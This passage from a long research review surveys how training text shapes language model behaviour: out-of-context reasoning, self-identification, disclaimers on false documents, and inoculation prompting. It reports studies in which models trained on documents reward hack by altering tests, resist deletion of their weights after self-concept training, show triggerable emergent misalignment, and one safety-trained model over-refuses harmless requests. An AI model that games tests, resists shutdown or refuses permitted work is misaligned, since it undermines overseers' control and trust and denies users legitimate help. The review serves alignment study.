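Models fail to store a fact properly when it always appears in the same words. After training on 300 copies of each description, GPT-3 gave the right kind of answer at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, and Berglund and colleagues attribute the difference to noise. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17%. The forty newspapers that print Hale's sentence word for word may therefore affect a model's behaviour less than they would if each worded the claim differently.

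A model may also be able to use a fact in only one direction. Training it on a sentence that names a man and then says he was mayor of a town in 2014 does not make it more likely to give his name when a prompt describes the mayor and asks who he was. Training a model on the fact that Pangolin answers in German therefore may not help it infer, when it is answering in German, that it is Pangolin.

That conclusion comes in the next step, recognising oneself. Berglund and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary Brad Pitt with amnesia, who reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He understands the story but does not look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. The basic test removed this difficulty by putting the chatbot's name in the prompt. In a harder version, the prompt referred only to the assistant made by a company called Latent, and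 separate training documents linked Latent to Pangolin. The best model scored 9% on this version, although one wording of the prompt led GPT-3 models to answer in German most of the time.

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction* (abduction is inference to the explanation that best fits the evidence), tested whether a model can recognise itself from its own conduct. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three chatbots, gave it a conversation in which its earlier replies were in German, and asked for its name. It answered "Pangolin", the name of the German-speaking chatbot, at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when it had no earlier replies. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, one that gives wrong yes-or-no answers and one that uses words beginning with vowels. Earlier replies full of such words made GPT-4o less likely to name the right chatbot. The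 smaller GPT-4o mini failed with all three.

The last step, acting on the fact, is harder than reciting it. Berglund and colleagues found that, given enough data, even their smallest models could recall the descriptions when asked in new ways. The models were much worse at behaving accordingly, and accuracy rose with model size. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found a similar limit in models with up to 110 billion parameters. The researchers wanted a model to follow several rules but demonstrated only some of them. Models learned a rule robustly only if midtraining or post-training included demonstrations of it.

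A description that produces no visible behaviour can still make the behaviour easier to learn later. Berglund and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train LLaMA-7B to write film reviews as Pangolin. The reward was up to 1 for a positive tone, plus 10 for writing in German, which the prompt did not mention. Models previously trained on descriptions of Pangolin wrote in German 88% of the time after 500 steps. Models trained on the same documents without the Pangolin descriptions never discovered the larger reward.

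Imran and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned GPT-4o in rounds on replies in which more and more words began with vowels. Half of the model's words began with vowels after four rounds if it had already been trained on a description of the vowel chatbot, and after seven if it had not. By the same reasoning, profiles of Hale could leave an assistant's behaviour unchanged and still make it learn her prejudice faster if later training happened to reward a little of it.

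### A push in one direction

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, examined what this kind of training changes inside a model. In one task, they fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to choose the safe option in various scenarios, without labelling that option as safe. They then tested whether the model could report that it was cautious, which the training data never stated.

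Wang and colleagues trained only a small add-on to the model and examined the list of numbers it contributed at each token. These lists pointed along nearly the same line whether the text was a training example or an account of the battle of Trafalgar. In the model trained to be safe, the direction corresponded to words for caution and reduction in several languages. They also replaced the add-on with a steering vector, a single fixed list of numbers trained to be added to the model's activations, and it worked as well as the add-on or better on most tasks. They suggest that a model already represents a concept such as caution and uses it for many purposes, so training that pushes the model towards the concept changes its behaviour well beyond the training task.

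If documents about Hale worked this way, their effect would be hard to confine to Hale, because a constant push towards hostility would act on every text. But the experiments used examples of choices, distances and calculations, not descriptions of a character. In the tasks about disguised cities and mathematical functions, Wang and colleagues tied the effect to a name by adding the vector only at the code name that stood for the city or function. Berglund and colleagues' seven chatbots need the same kind of tie, because a model has to answer in German as Pangolin and with a calling code as Aardvark. A constant push may explain how a broad trait spreads, but it explains less convincingly how a model keeps one character's habits separate from another's.

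### Descriptions of AI in pretraining

The chatbot experiments used small sets of documents almost entirely about the chatbots. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions also matter when they make up a small part of a model's training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens and varied what the text contained about AI. One model trained on ordinary web text. For another, a filter based on word lists flagged about 9% of the data and removed most discussion of AI. Two more trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about an AI in a difficult situation. In one model's documents the AI chose a misaligned action, such as deceiving its developers, and in the other's it chose an aligned one. The documents imitated research papers, news stories, textbook chapters and science fiction,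 and included the AI's reasons for rejecting the other action.

Tice and colleagues asked the models 4,174 questions. In each, they told the model that it was an AI, described a situation and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. For 2,671 questions, they had generated documents about similar situations. They drew the other 1,503 from textbooks and generated no documents for them. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last two columns are for the same models after identical post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

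| Training text | Before post-training, covered topics | Before post-training, held-out topics | After post-training, covered topics | After post-training, held-out topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 34 | 31 |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31 | 22 | 28 | 23 |
| Misaligned-AI documents added throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 | 15 |
| Misaligned-AI documents added at the very end | 74 | 68 | 43 | 38 |
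| Aligned-AI documents added throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 |

The aligned documents had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to topics they did not cover. Many of them described an AI that considered the harmful option and rejected it. The model trained on them made far fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on data with most discussion of AI removed, so on this test, describing a harmful idea along with an objection to it worked better than leaving it out. This comparison somewhat overstates the documents' benefit, because they closely resembled the test questions. Stories about kind AI companions helped much less, perhaps because they were mostly plot and scenery.

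The effect of the misaligned documents is harder to interpret. When they were spread through training, they raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% on the topics they covered and had no effect on other topics. Guessing between two options gives 50%, so this model was choosing more or less at random. But a tenth as much synthetic text had a strong effect when it came in the last billion tokens of training, even on topics it didn't cover.

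After post-training, the model trained on misaligned documents throughout made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model, 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early practice with bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to target. If so, timing also matters, because the model that saw such documents at the end was still worse than the ordinary one, at 43%. They trained one model per condition, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. They also found that teaching a model better expectations about AI through aligned documents did not protect it from emergent misalignment in later training.

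### Two accounts of the same model

The aligned and misaligned documents were all about AI in general. In 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic used documents about their own model, Claude, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. A model reward hacks when it earns a high score by defeating the purpose of a task, for example by altering the test that grades its code. The researchers generated two sets of documents. In one, Claude always reward hacks when it gets the chance, and this is the most efficient way to earn reward. In the other, Claude never reward hacks, and following the user's intent is the most efficient way. Neither set contained an example of a model reward hacking.

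The researchers trained several pretrained models further on one set or the other and then gave them tasks that tempted them to cheat. They also checked the models' written reasoning for signs of seeking reward. The table gives the percentage of responses that showed cheating and the percentage that showed reward seeking, for the largest model in one series and for a separate model, Haiku.

| Model and behaviour | Before the documents | "Always" documents | "Never" documents |
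|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, reward hacking | 4.7 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| Largest model, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.5 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1 | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| Haiku, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.3 |

Words about reward hacking and machine learning were about equally common in both sets. If a model learned only the words, both sets should have changed its behaviour in the same direction, but one made it cheat more and the other made it cheat less. Two of the smaller models did not fully follow this pattern.

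Reward-seeking reasoning rose after training on both sets of documents, though much less after the "never" set. Hu and colleagues think it still rose there because some of those documents discuss maximising reward to argue that honesty achieves it. Training on text that explains a temptation to dismiss it may therefore still lead a model to think about that temptation.

The two sets make opposite claims about what Claude does, though they can look like approval and disapproval of it. An article condemning Claude for cheating at every opportunity would still belong with the "always" documents. A direct test of stance would keep the alleged conduct the same and change only the writer's judgement of it, for instance by presenting reward hacking as acceptable.

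The distinction between condemning behaviour and predicting it matters because critics of AI often do both in the same sentence. Web text about AI includes safety research that describes deceptive systems in order to prevent them, and fiction about murderous computers. When Tice and colleagues filtered out most discussion of AI, misaligned choices fell from 45% to 31%, as we would expect if a prediction can shape a model's behaviour even when the writer disapproves of that behaviour. But the filter removed so much other text that this explanation remains a guess. A critic of Hale also describes bad behaviour, but attributes it to Hale, so a model has less reason to apply the description to itself.

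The effects on Claude mostly weakened with further training. Before realistic post-training, the Haiku model trained on "always" documents tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of programming tasks, against 0.02% for the model without documents. Realistic post-training brought this rate to about zero and left only slight increases in ordinary reward hacking. Some influence could remain hidden, as it did in the chatbot experiments. In another test, Hu and colleagues suppressed reward-seeking with ordinary fine-tuning and then rewarded the models for cheating. All of them cheated more, but those trained on the "always" documents reasoned about reward far more often. The document sets contained 92 million and 150 million tokens on a single theme, much heavier exposure than most facts about an AI would get in web text.

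### Whose description applies to the model

A description of Claude applies to Claude by name, but a model has to connect a description of AI in general to itself. There is some evidence that models do this. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found, across nine evaluations, that models' accounts of their own behaviour mostly describe AI assistants in general. A model with little specific knowledge of itself could easily take a general claim about assistants as a claim about itself.

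Models probably learn how chatbots are described during pretraining, and learn to identify as chatbots mostly during post-training. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted phrases in the training data of small open models. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurred 0.28 times per billion tokens in the pretraining corpus Dolma and 2,664 times per billion in the example dialogues used for fine-tuning. Phrases that report a chatbot's speech, such as "the chatbot said", occurred 1,415 times in Dolma's 2.6 trillion tokens, or about 0.5 times per billion. They occurred once in all the post-training data, which is too small a sample to compare.

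The models' own writing changed in the same way. At the end of pretraining, OLMo 2 1B produced about six continuations in which an AI spoke as "I" for every hundred that mentioned an AI in the third person. After post-training, it produced 195 per hundred. Most of the earlier first-person cases came from prompts to continue a story about a chatbot. When Šekrst removed the formatting that marks the assistant's turn, the post-trained model's first-person references to being an AI fell from 33.8% of continuations to 5.2%. A description of AI therefore seems to apply most strongly when the prompt identifies the model as an AI or the chat format implies it.

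The prompt can also link a model to a character described in its training text. Tice and colleagues trained a model on stories they had written about a virtuous being identified only by a special marker, then told the model that it was that being. It made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model, but its training text had also been filtered, which probably accounts for part of the improvement.

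Training can even change what a model counts as itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) fine-tuned five open-weight models on statements about what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights (its trained parameters), its current running process or its goals. Although the statements expressed no wishes or intentions, models that identified with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to delete them. They also recognised an identical copy running elsewhere as themselves in 70% of answers, compared with under 1% before training. Because the statements were the assistant's own replies, the results show how much a model's behaviour depends on its idea of itself, but not what it would learn about itself from a stranger's article.

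*Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that a model can pick up habits from stories about human characters, so a description of a human bigot may affect its behaviour even though the model is not human. The researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 short stories with only human characters, half about a helpful character and half about a dismissive one. When told not to do something, one type of character began talking about bees and the other about crows. The researchers also ran the experiment with the animals swapped. In ordinary chats, the assistant showed the helpful character's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. When the researchers instructed the model to be dismissive, the preference reversed. It had learned both habits and expressed the one belonging to the character it was playing.

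The resemblance can be subtle. In another set of stories, the helpers differed only in the university named on a cup or sweatshirt. GPT-4.1 adopted the habits of helpers from elite universities 49.6% of the time and those of the other helpers 21.7% of the time. A character also doesn't have to state an attitude for a model to adopt it. Some stories showed a helper whose body language suggested a dislike of spreadsheets but who still gave good advice about them. After training on these, Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional-support task 16% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories.

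Captain Vorse, who locks families in granaries, should therefore have little influence on an assistant's default manner. A letting agent who is courteous and helpful to everyone but always finds a reason to refuse Norlanders could have much more, even if the narrator only describes what the agent does. A related experiment supports this concern. In 100 of 6,000 stories, a helpful character began giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. After training on these stories, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one.

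In most of these experiments, however, the assistant wrote the stories in reply to user requests. This format may strengthen the effect, as it did with Sam's thoughts. The preference for similar characters also appeared in a base model trained on the stories as plain documents, so the format does not explain all of it.

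## Whether labels and disclaimers change what is learned

The stories and profiles in those experiments had no warnings. A label is the easiest warning for a developer to add, because a classifier can decide where labels go and the text doesn't have to be rewritten. The label might be a sentence at the top of Councillor Hale's speech marking her accusation as false, or a special token that appears only beside hateful passages.

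A label can affect how a model reads a passage, where it later repeats the content, and how much it absorbs. A model that reads the label on Hale's speech can tell a user that the accusation is false. A model that confines the accusation repeats it when the label is present and rarely otherwise. A model that discounts the speech is less biased against Norlanders after training than it would have been if the speech had no label. Only discounting directly concerns endorsement, and a model can read and confine well without it.

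### Labels in a prompt

Models don't always give a label its proper weight even when it is in front of them. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), researchers gave Gemma and Qwen models 200 multiple-choice questions, each with a prediction from a source whose accuracy they stated. With four options and a stated accuracy r, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the predicted answer by

r ÷ ((1 − r) ÷ 3)

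At 25% accuracy the factor is 1, so the prediction gives no information about the correct answer. At 0% the factor is 0, so the model should rule out the predicted answer. Both models moved substantially towards the predicted answer in both cases.

Models also differ a good deal in how much a source's stated reliability affects them. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attributed a wrong answer to a source and varied the source's stated reliability. As stated reliability rose from 20% to 90%, the rate of deference rose from 1.3% to 58.6% for Gemma, from 2.6% to 20.3% for Claude, and from 7.4% to 9.6% for GPT-5.4. Deferring to a source with a stated reliability of 90% is not necessarily a mistake, since the stated reliability is evidence.

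A model can know which sources are reliable without using that knowledge. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), models' ratings of sources correlated moderately with reference ratings (0.41), but a source's reliability had almost no relationship with how far the models changed their answers (0.03). Bigger and newer models were better at judging claims but not at weighing sources. This may be partly because the models got each source's claim secondhand, from a user. A news report also gives Hale's speech secondhand.

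### Random tags for reliable and unreliable sources

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested discounting without relying on words the model already understood. They took questions about 4,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random string. For example, a question might ask what "xyz" did, with the answer "Queen". Separate training examples, called definitions, linked each string to a name, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Every definition began with a tag, also a random string.

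The experiment had two stages:

1. The researchers fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model, Pythia, on definitions and questions together. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers. Definitions with the other tag never did, so "abc" might stand for Socrates in its definition while the answers about "abc" described someone else.
2. They then fine-tuned the model on definitions alone, for new strings and new people. Some had the reliable tag and some had the unreliable one, but all of them were correct by the standard of the final test.

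Afterwards the model answered questions about the new strings better if their definitions had the reliable tag. The gap was small but held up over 20 repetitions. The second stage contained no questions, so nothing in it rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. The model also learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, so its loss did not show that it was absorbing one kind more than the other.

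In a variation on the first stage, the researchers used tags that were sometimes wrong. When a tag was right only half the time, the model ignored it. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one. If real sources work like this, a false accusation in a newspaper with a good record could do more damage than the same accusation on a forum known for lies.

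One result does not fit a simple explanation based on trust. The researchers also gave some second-stage definitions a tag that was new to the model. When they asked directly for the name behind a string, the model did better with the new tag than with the reliable one. They could not explain this, and when they trained on both stages' data together, the model did better with the reliable tag. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to treat two sources differently, but weaker evidence that a source's good record makes the model learn more from it than from an unfamiliar source.

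In a side experiment, the researchers skipped the first stage and replaced the tags with the ordinary words "is" and "is not". The model linked strings to names better after "is" than after "is not", but it did no better on questions about facts such as a person's country.

The researchers' main explanation concerns gradients. A gradient is the list of adjustments to a model's parameters that would change its loss on an example fastest. If the model takes a small training step of size η on a definition, the loss on a related question changes by roughly

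−η × (gradient for the question · gradient for the definition)

where the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. When the gradients point in similar directions, learning the definition also helps with the question. When they are unrelated, the model can memorise the definition and gain almost nothing.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured the gradients in a model that had completed only the first stage of training. The gradients for new definitions were more closely aligned with those for the matching questions when the definitions had the reliable tag than when they had the unreliable tag. The first stage had therefore changed what later training would do. Training on larger batches, which should weaken the pressure towards aligned gradients, also weakened the effect. But larger batches made the model worse at everything else too, so that test is inconclusive.

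The model seems to discount unreliable definitions during learning. A probe of its activations during a question could not detect which tag the definition had, or even whether there had been a definition. That makes it unlikely that the model stores both kinds of definition and recalls the tags to ignore the unreliable ones when it answers.

### Disclaimers on false documents

Real disclaimers use words that a model already understands, which ought to make them more effective than random strings. The experiments in *Believe It or Not* suggest otherwise. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents per claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. Their 24 false claims fell into four groups:

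- Events after the end of the model's training data, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries.
- Earlier events that could have happened but didn't, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour.
- Subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane.
- Egregious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

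They tested belief by asking about the claim directly, having the model choose between the true and false versions, and giving it detailed accounts of both and asking which was more likely. They also set tasks in which the claim mattered but was never mentioned. For example, a model that had learned that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven. Without disclaimers, models generally held on to the plausible claims on these tests, and even defended them through several rounds of argument.

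A general disclaimer at the top of every document weakened belief only in the egregious claims. A longer version that also summarised the false account and pointed out which parts were untrue had little or no effect on the other claims. More conspicuous markers, including a note that the document was a fake from "Makebelievistan", did no better. Moving the warning into a chat, in either the user's message or the assistant's reply, did not help either.

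The model's belief was also about the same whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all. Random tags did make a difference in the other experiment, but those tags predicted which definitions would help with the questions. Nothing in the synthetic documents rewarded the model for doubting an obscure institute, and pretraining had evidently not given it a strong habit of doing so.

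*Believe It or Not* also shows that training can limit where a model mentions a claim without making the model believe it much less. Models trained only on synthetic documents asserting a false claim brought it up in answers to distantly related questions. The researchers then mixed in web pages, put a short meaningless tag before each synthetic document and masked the tag from the loss. The resulting models mentioned the claim much less often in unrelated answers but believed it almost as strongly when asked about it. A model trained this way on Hale's speeches might never bring up her accusation unprompted but still agree with it when a user raises the subject.

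Training can also teach a model to treat a label as a sign that a statement is true. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a tag containing the fact. They then put facts the model had never trained on inside the tag and counted how often it acted on them without citing the prompt. On simple questions, the rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the original model's intermediate activations when it processed a false tagged fact, but largely disappeared after the training. Under pushback, the model gave up these beliefs more easily than beliefs from ordinary synthetic documents.

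### Tags for harmful text

Labels for harm have worked better, though most of the tests measure whether the labels confine the harmful behavior. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested conditional training on a model with 124 million parameters. An automatic scorer rated each sentence of the training text for toxicity, and a token before the sentence marked it as good or bad. When prompted with the "good" token, the model produced text with an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained on the same text without tokens.

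*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) reports that a model trained with the tokens throughout pretraining always did better on prompts designed to provoke bad output than one trained with them only for the last 330 million tokens of training.

The scorer rated each sentence separately, so it would probably give "Norlanders are thieves" the bad token whether the sentence appeared in a hostile post or a news report. The same scorer also graded the results, so the model succeeded partly by learning what this scorer rates as bad.

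Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, inserted the same harmfulness tag at random positions in passages that their classifiers had flagged as unsafe, and never in safe text. The tags amounted to 5% of each passage's length, which worked better than 3% or 10%. The tag can also help filter the model's output. At each step of generation, a search procedure checks how likely the tag is to come next after each candidate continuation and drops the half where it is most likely.

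Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training, so the models were tested after a further round of fine-tuning on school maths problems. Attacks succeeded about 8% of the time against the model with tags in pretraining, and about 30% against a model with ordinary pretraining and tags only in fine-tuning.

The 22-point gap probably overstates the tag's effect. The model with tags in pretraining also seems to have trained on rewritten harmful pages, refusals and moral lessons. A model with that extra data, and apparently no tag, had an attack success rate of 20.0%. On those figures, the tag accounts for about 12 of the 22 points, and some of those 12 may be due to the search procedure.

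General reluctance to answer may explain part of the remainder. Minder and colleagues found that the released model refused 33.2% of harmless requests, compared with 13.6% to 17.2% for the models in their own comparison. When they replaced its post-training with theirs, it refused 17.3%, but attacks succeeded more often. Maini and colleagues, using a different set of harmless requests, found no such increase in refusals.

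*Deep Ignorance* (2025) offers a possible reason why labels for harm look more effective than labels for falsehood. It speculates that exposure to harmful text can help a model resist general tendencies such as toxicity, which don't require precise knowledge, but probably doesn't help with specific facts. "Norlanders are thieves" is both an insult and a factual claim, so a tag might curb the insulting tone without stopping the model from learning the claim.

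### Why a model learns past a warning it understands

When a trained model is asked whether to trust a document, its parameters stay fixed and any disclaimer is one more piece of evidence. Training, however, changes the parameters. Suppose a training document opens with a general disclaimer and then wrongly gives the baking temperature as 450°F. The model may take the disclaimer fully into account and still assign "450" a low probability, because the disclaimer doesn't reveal which falsehood is coming. Training raises that probability, and some of the increase can carry over to honest recipes.

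This can't be the whole explanation. The longer disclaimers in *Believe It or Not* summarised the false account in advance, which made it easier for the model to predict, but the model still learned plausible claims.

The researchers tested several other explanations for why the models believed the claims despite the warning. The models had noticed the warning, since they readily identified the documents as false when asked, and more conspicuous markers changed nothing. Models that had first trained on 40,000 paraphrases of an article explaining how researchers implant beliefs with synthetic documents believed the claims just as strongly, so ignorance of the technique was not the cause. The original Llama model rated most of the documents as highly synthetic and still absorbed their claims, so they did not have to look genuine.

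The researchers did stop the learning when they trained the model on chats whose system prompt gave the false account, described it as false and told the model to pretend it was true. Once they removed the prompt, the model no longer treated any of the claims as true. They suggest that the instruction put the model in a role, and that training changed this role instead of the model's ordinary truthful character. The same instruction at the top of a document only partly prevented the learning. The results fit their explanation, but they did not examine the model's internals for a separate role.

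How plausible a model finds a claim before finetuning may matter more than the label. In *Believe It or Not*, the probability that the model gave to the false version before finetuning explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests of belief. Pretraining data contains a great deal of physics that contradicts an inverse cube law of gravity, but nothing that contradicts a charge of theft in a town the model has never heard of. Hale's accusation therefore belongs with the claims that disclaimers barely weakened.

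## How stated intent changes what fine-tuning on bad behaviour teaches

Disclaimers did little to stop models from learning plausible falsehoods, but an instruction to pretend that the falsehoods were true stopped them. An instruction gives a reason for the reply. If a user asks for insecure code because she teaches a security class, the assistant that writes it may only be doing what she asked, so the code is weak evidence about the assistant's character.

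### The security class

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley's group tested the effect of stated intent in its original study of emergent misalignment. The researchers kept the assistant's insecure code but rewrote the users' messages so that each one asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason. Models trained on this educational version did not become broadly misaligned.

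The persona calculation, in which one piece of unrequested insecure code raised the chance of a malicious Assistant from 0.01 to 0.34, predicts this. Suppose that, when asked, both characters write such code with probability 0.5:

P(malicious) = (0.01 × 0.5) ÷ (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.5) = 0.005 ÷ 0.5 = 0.01

The likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability stays at 0.01 however many examples follow. But this holds only if the two characters are exactly equally willing. If the helpful character agreed only 45% of the time, the malicious character would be the more likely one after 44 examples and nearly certain after 6,000. Some helpful people would hesitate over such a request, so the strict calculation predicts more misalignment than Betley's group found. As with the unrequested code, evidence seems to accumulate much less fully in fine-tuning than it would under Bayes' rule.

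The evidence from smaller models is more mixed. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared the losses and gradients that the same insecure code produces in a Qwen2.5 model under the plain and educational requests, and concluded that the model picks up intent from the request. Nadaf also found a difference, but a small one, when measuring how far the first training step would shift Qwen2.5-14B towards misaligned answers on unrelated questions. Plain insecure code produced a larger shift than educational code in 69% of 75 groups of prompts, but the difference was only about 7% of the shift common to both. A step on harmless chat produced a larger shift than either kind of code.

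After 375 steps the difference had disappeared from the model's answers. Models trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the educational version and none for the original model. These rates are low and based on 400 answers per model, so they don't show that an educational request does harm, but we can't assume that other models will have the protective effect seen in GPT-4o.

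### Asking for the bad behaviour in advance

In October 2025, two groups turned the idea into a training method that both called inoculation prompting. A developer who has to train on flawed examples adds an instruction to produce the flaw, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, began with a harmless case, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily the model would learn both habits. When every training example carried the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, and often in capitals. When the prompt was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

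They then tried "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking, and odd tastes in art and music, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. The same prompt sharply reduced broad misalignment in all three. But the prompt had to describe the problem. One about code that often contains a subtle error worked, while a similarly worded placebo that didn't mention errors did not. Calling the assistant "malicious" almost eliminated the misalignment, and calling it only "evil" was much less effective.

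Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the behaviour less surprising to the model. If we treat the choice of language as a single prediction, an instruction that raises the probability of Spanish from 0.01 to 0.9 cuts the loss from 4.6 to 0.1. Training then puts little pressure on the model to use Spanish in general.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, report results that fit this explanation. They measured how strongly each candidate instruction brought out the bad behaviour before training and how well it protected the model when used in training. The last column gives the correlation between the two.

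| Bad behaviour | Training data | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Code written to pass only the visible test | Mixtral Instruct | 0.57 |
| Sycophancy | Maths replies that always tell the user he is right | Gemma 2B Instruct | 0.57 |
| A false shortcut | Restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambiance goes with a high rating | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.90 |
| Abuse | Persuasive but insulting replies from a Reddit debating forum | Qwen-2-7B base | 0.69 |

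The correlation doesn't help with a model that ignores the instruction. No prompt made the Qwen base model reward hack before training, so the measure could not rank the prompts. Yet after training with two of the four prompts, the model wrote more correct solutions than before, even though all of its training examples were hacks.

The method is also sensitive to wording. Telling Gemma to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked far better than telling it to "respond as if" it was. Of the four datasets, the Reddit data is the closest to Councillor Hale's speeches. On that data, four of five instructions reduced harassment, and "Write a very mean and disrespectful response" reduced it more than a plain request for harassment did. The fifth, which asked for a reply that would trigger a moderation filter, did not work.

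One of Tan's experiments suggests that the attitude in the instruction doesn't always matter. GPT-4.1 named the owl as its favourite animal about 10% of the time. After fine-tuning on lists of numbers written by a copy of itself that had been told to love owls, it did so 25% of the time. Adding an instruction to love owls during fine-tuning prevented the increase, and so did an instruction to hate owls, but an instruction to love birds in general did not. Tan and colleagues suspect that the training had mainly made the word "owl" more prominent. If something similar happens with "thieves", an instruction that mentions the word could protect a model, whatever it says about Norlanders.

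According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that inoculation prompting cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% when models learned to reward hack in production reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic had begun using it to train Claude. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, add that Anthropic used it in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the protective effect in Llama 3.3 70B but note that another replication found no measurable benefit.

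### What inoculated models still learn

Inoculated models still learn from their bad examples. Tan and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code under the "malicious, evil" prompt still wrote highly insecure code without the prompt, but did not show the malice it named. Models trained on the educational version also kept writing highly insecure code. Inoculated models trained on reward hacking likewise kept using the small cheats they were trained on, but were much less likely to cheat on unfamiliar coding problems.

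The broad misalignment also comes back when a prompt resembles the training data. Dubiński and colleagues retested the educational dataset on GPT-4.1, putting each question inside a message about preparing class materials. The message even stated that the answer would contain no deliberate errors. The table compares that result with two from inoculated models.

| Model and training | What was counted | No added prompt | Prompt recalling the training |
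|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for a class | Misaligned answers | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmful advice, inoculated | Misaligned answers | 1.2% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4.1, facts about Hitler, inoculated | Answers giving its name as Hitler | At most 1% in 7 of 10 models | Nearly 100% |

With the classroom message, GPT-4o, the model in the original study, gave only 0.3% misaligned answers. The Qwen figures come from *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026). That paper used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", so some of the 48.1% may come from the model simply following that prompt.

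Harmless prompts can trigger misaligned answers in inoculated models, which obedience can't explain. Inoculated GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same instruction had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. Some models trained on the facts about Hitler with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" later took on the Hitler persona when told never to adopt unexpected characters. The results varied a great deal between training runs, and another inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers.

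To predict which prompts would act as triggers, Kwon and colleagues compared the model's internal state just before it answers with its average state on the inoculated training examples. For misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity between these states had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the strength of the trigger, against 0.67 for the similarity of the prompts' text. For a habit of writing in capitals, the figures were 0.90 and −0.24. A prompt can therefore share few words with the training instruction and still put the model in much the same state, although the correlation doesn't prove that the state causes the behaviour.

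Models can learn to tie bad behaviour to a context even when no intent is stated. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest safe. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but did so 4.3% of the time when asked how to make one in the maritime industry. The researchers suggest that training lowers the loss partly by changing the model's general tendencies and partly by teaching it tendencies for particular contexts. Stating an intent reduces the general change and gives the model another context to attach the behaviour to.

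### Whose answers the model trains on

How much misalignment remains depends partly on which model wrote the training examples. Dubiński and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. They discarded every reply containing a word that began with "a", so that a model training on its own replies would still have something to learn. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on either its own replies or Qwen3-32B's, with the same instruction attached.

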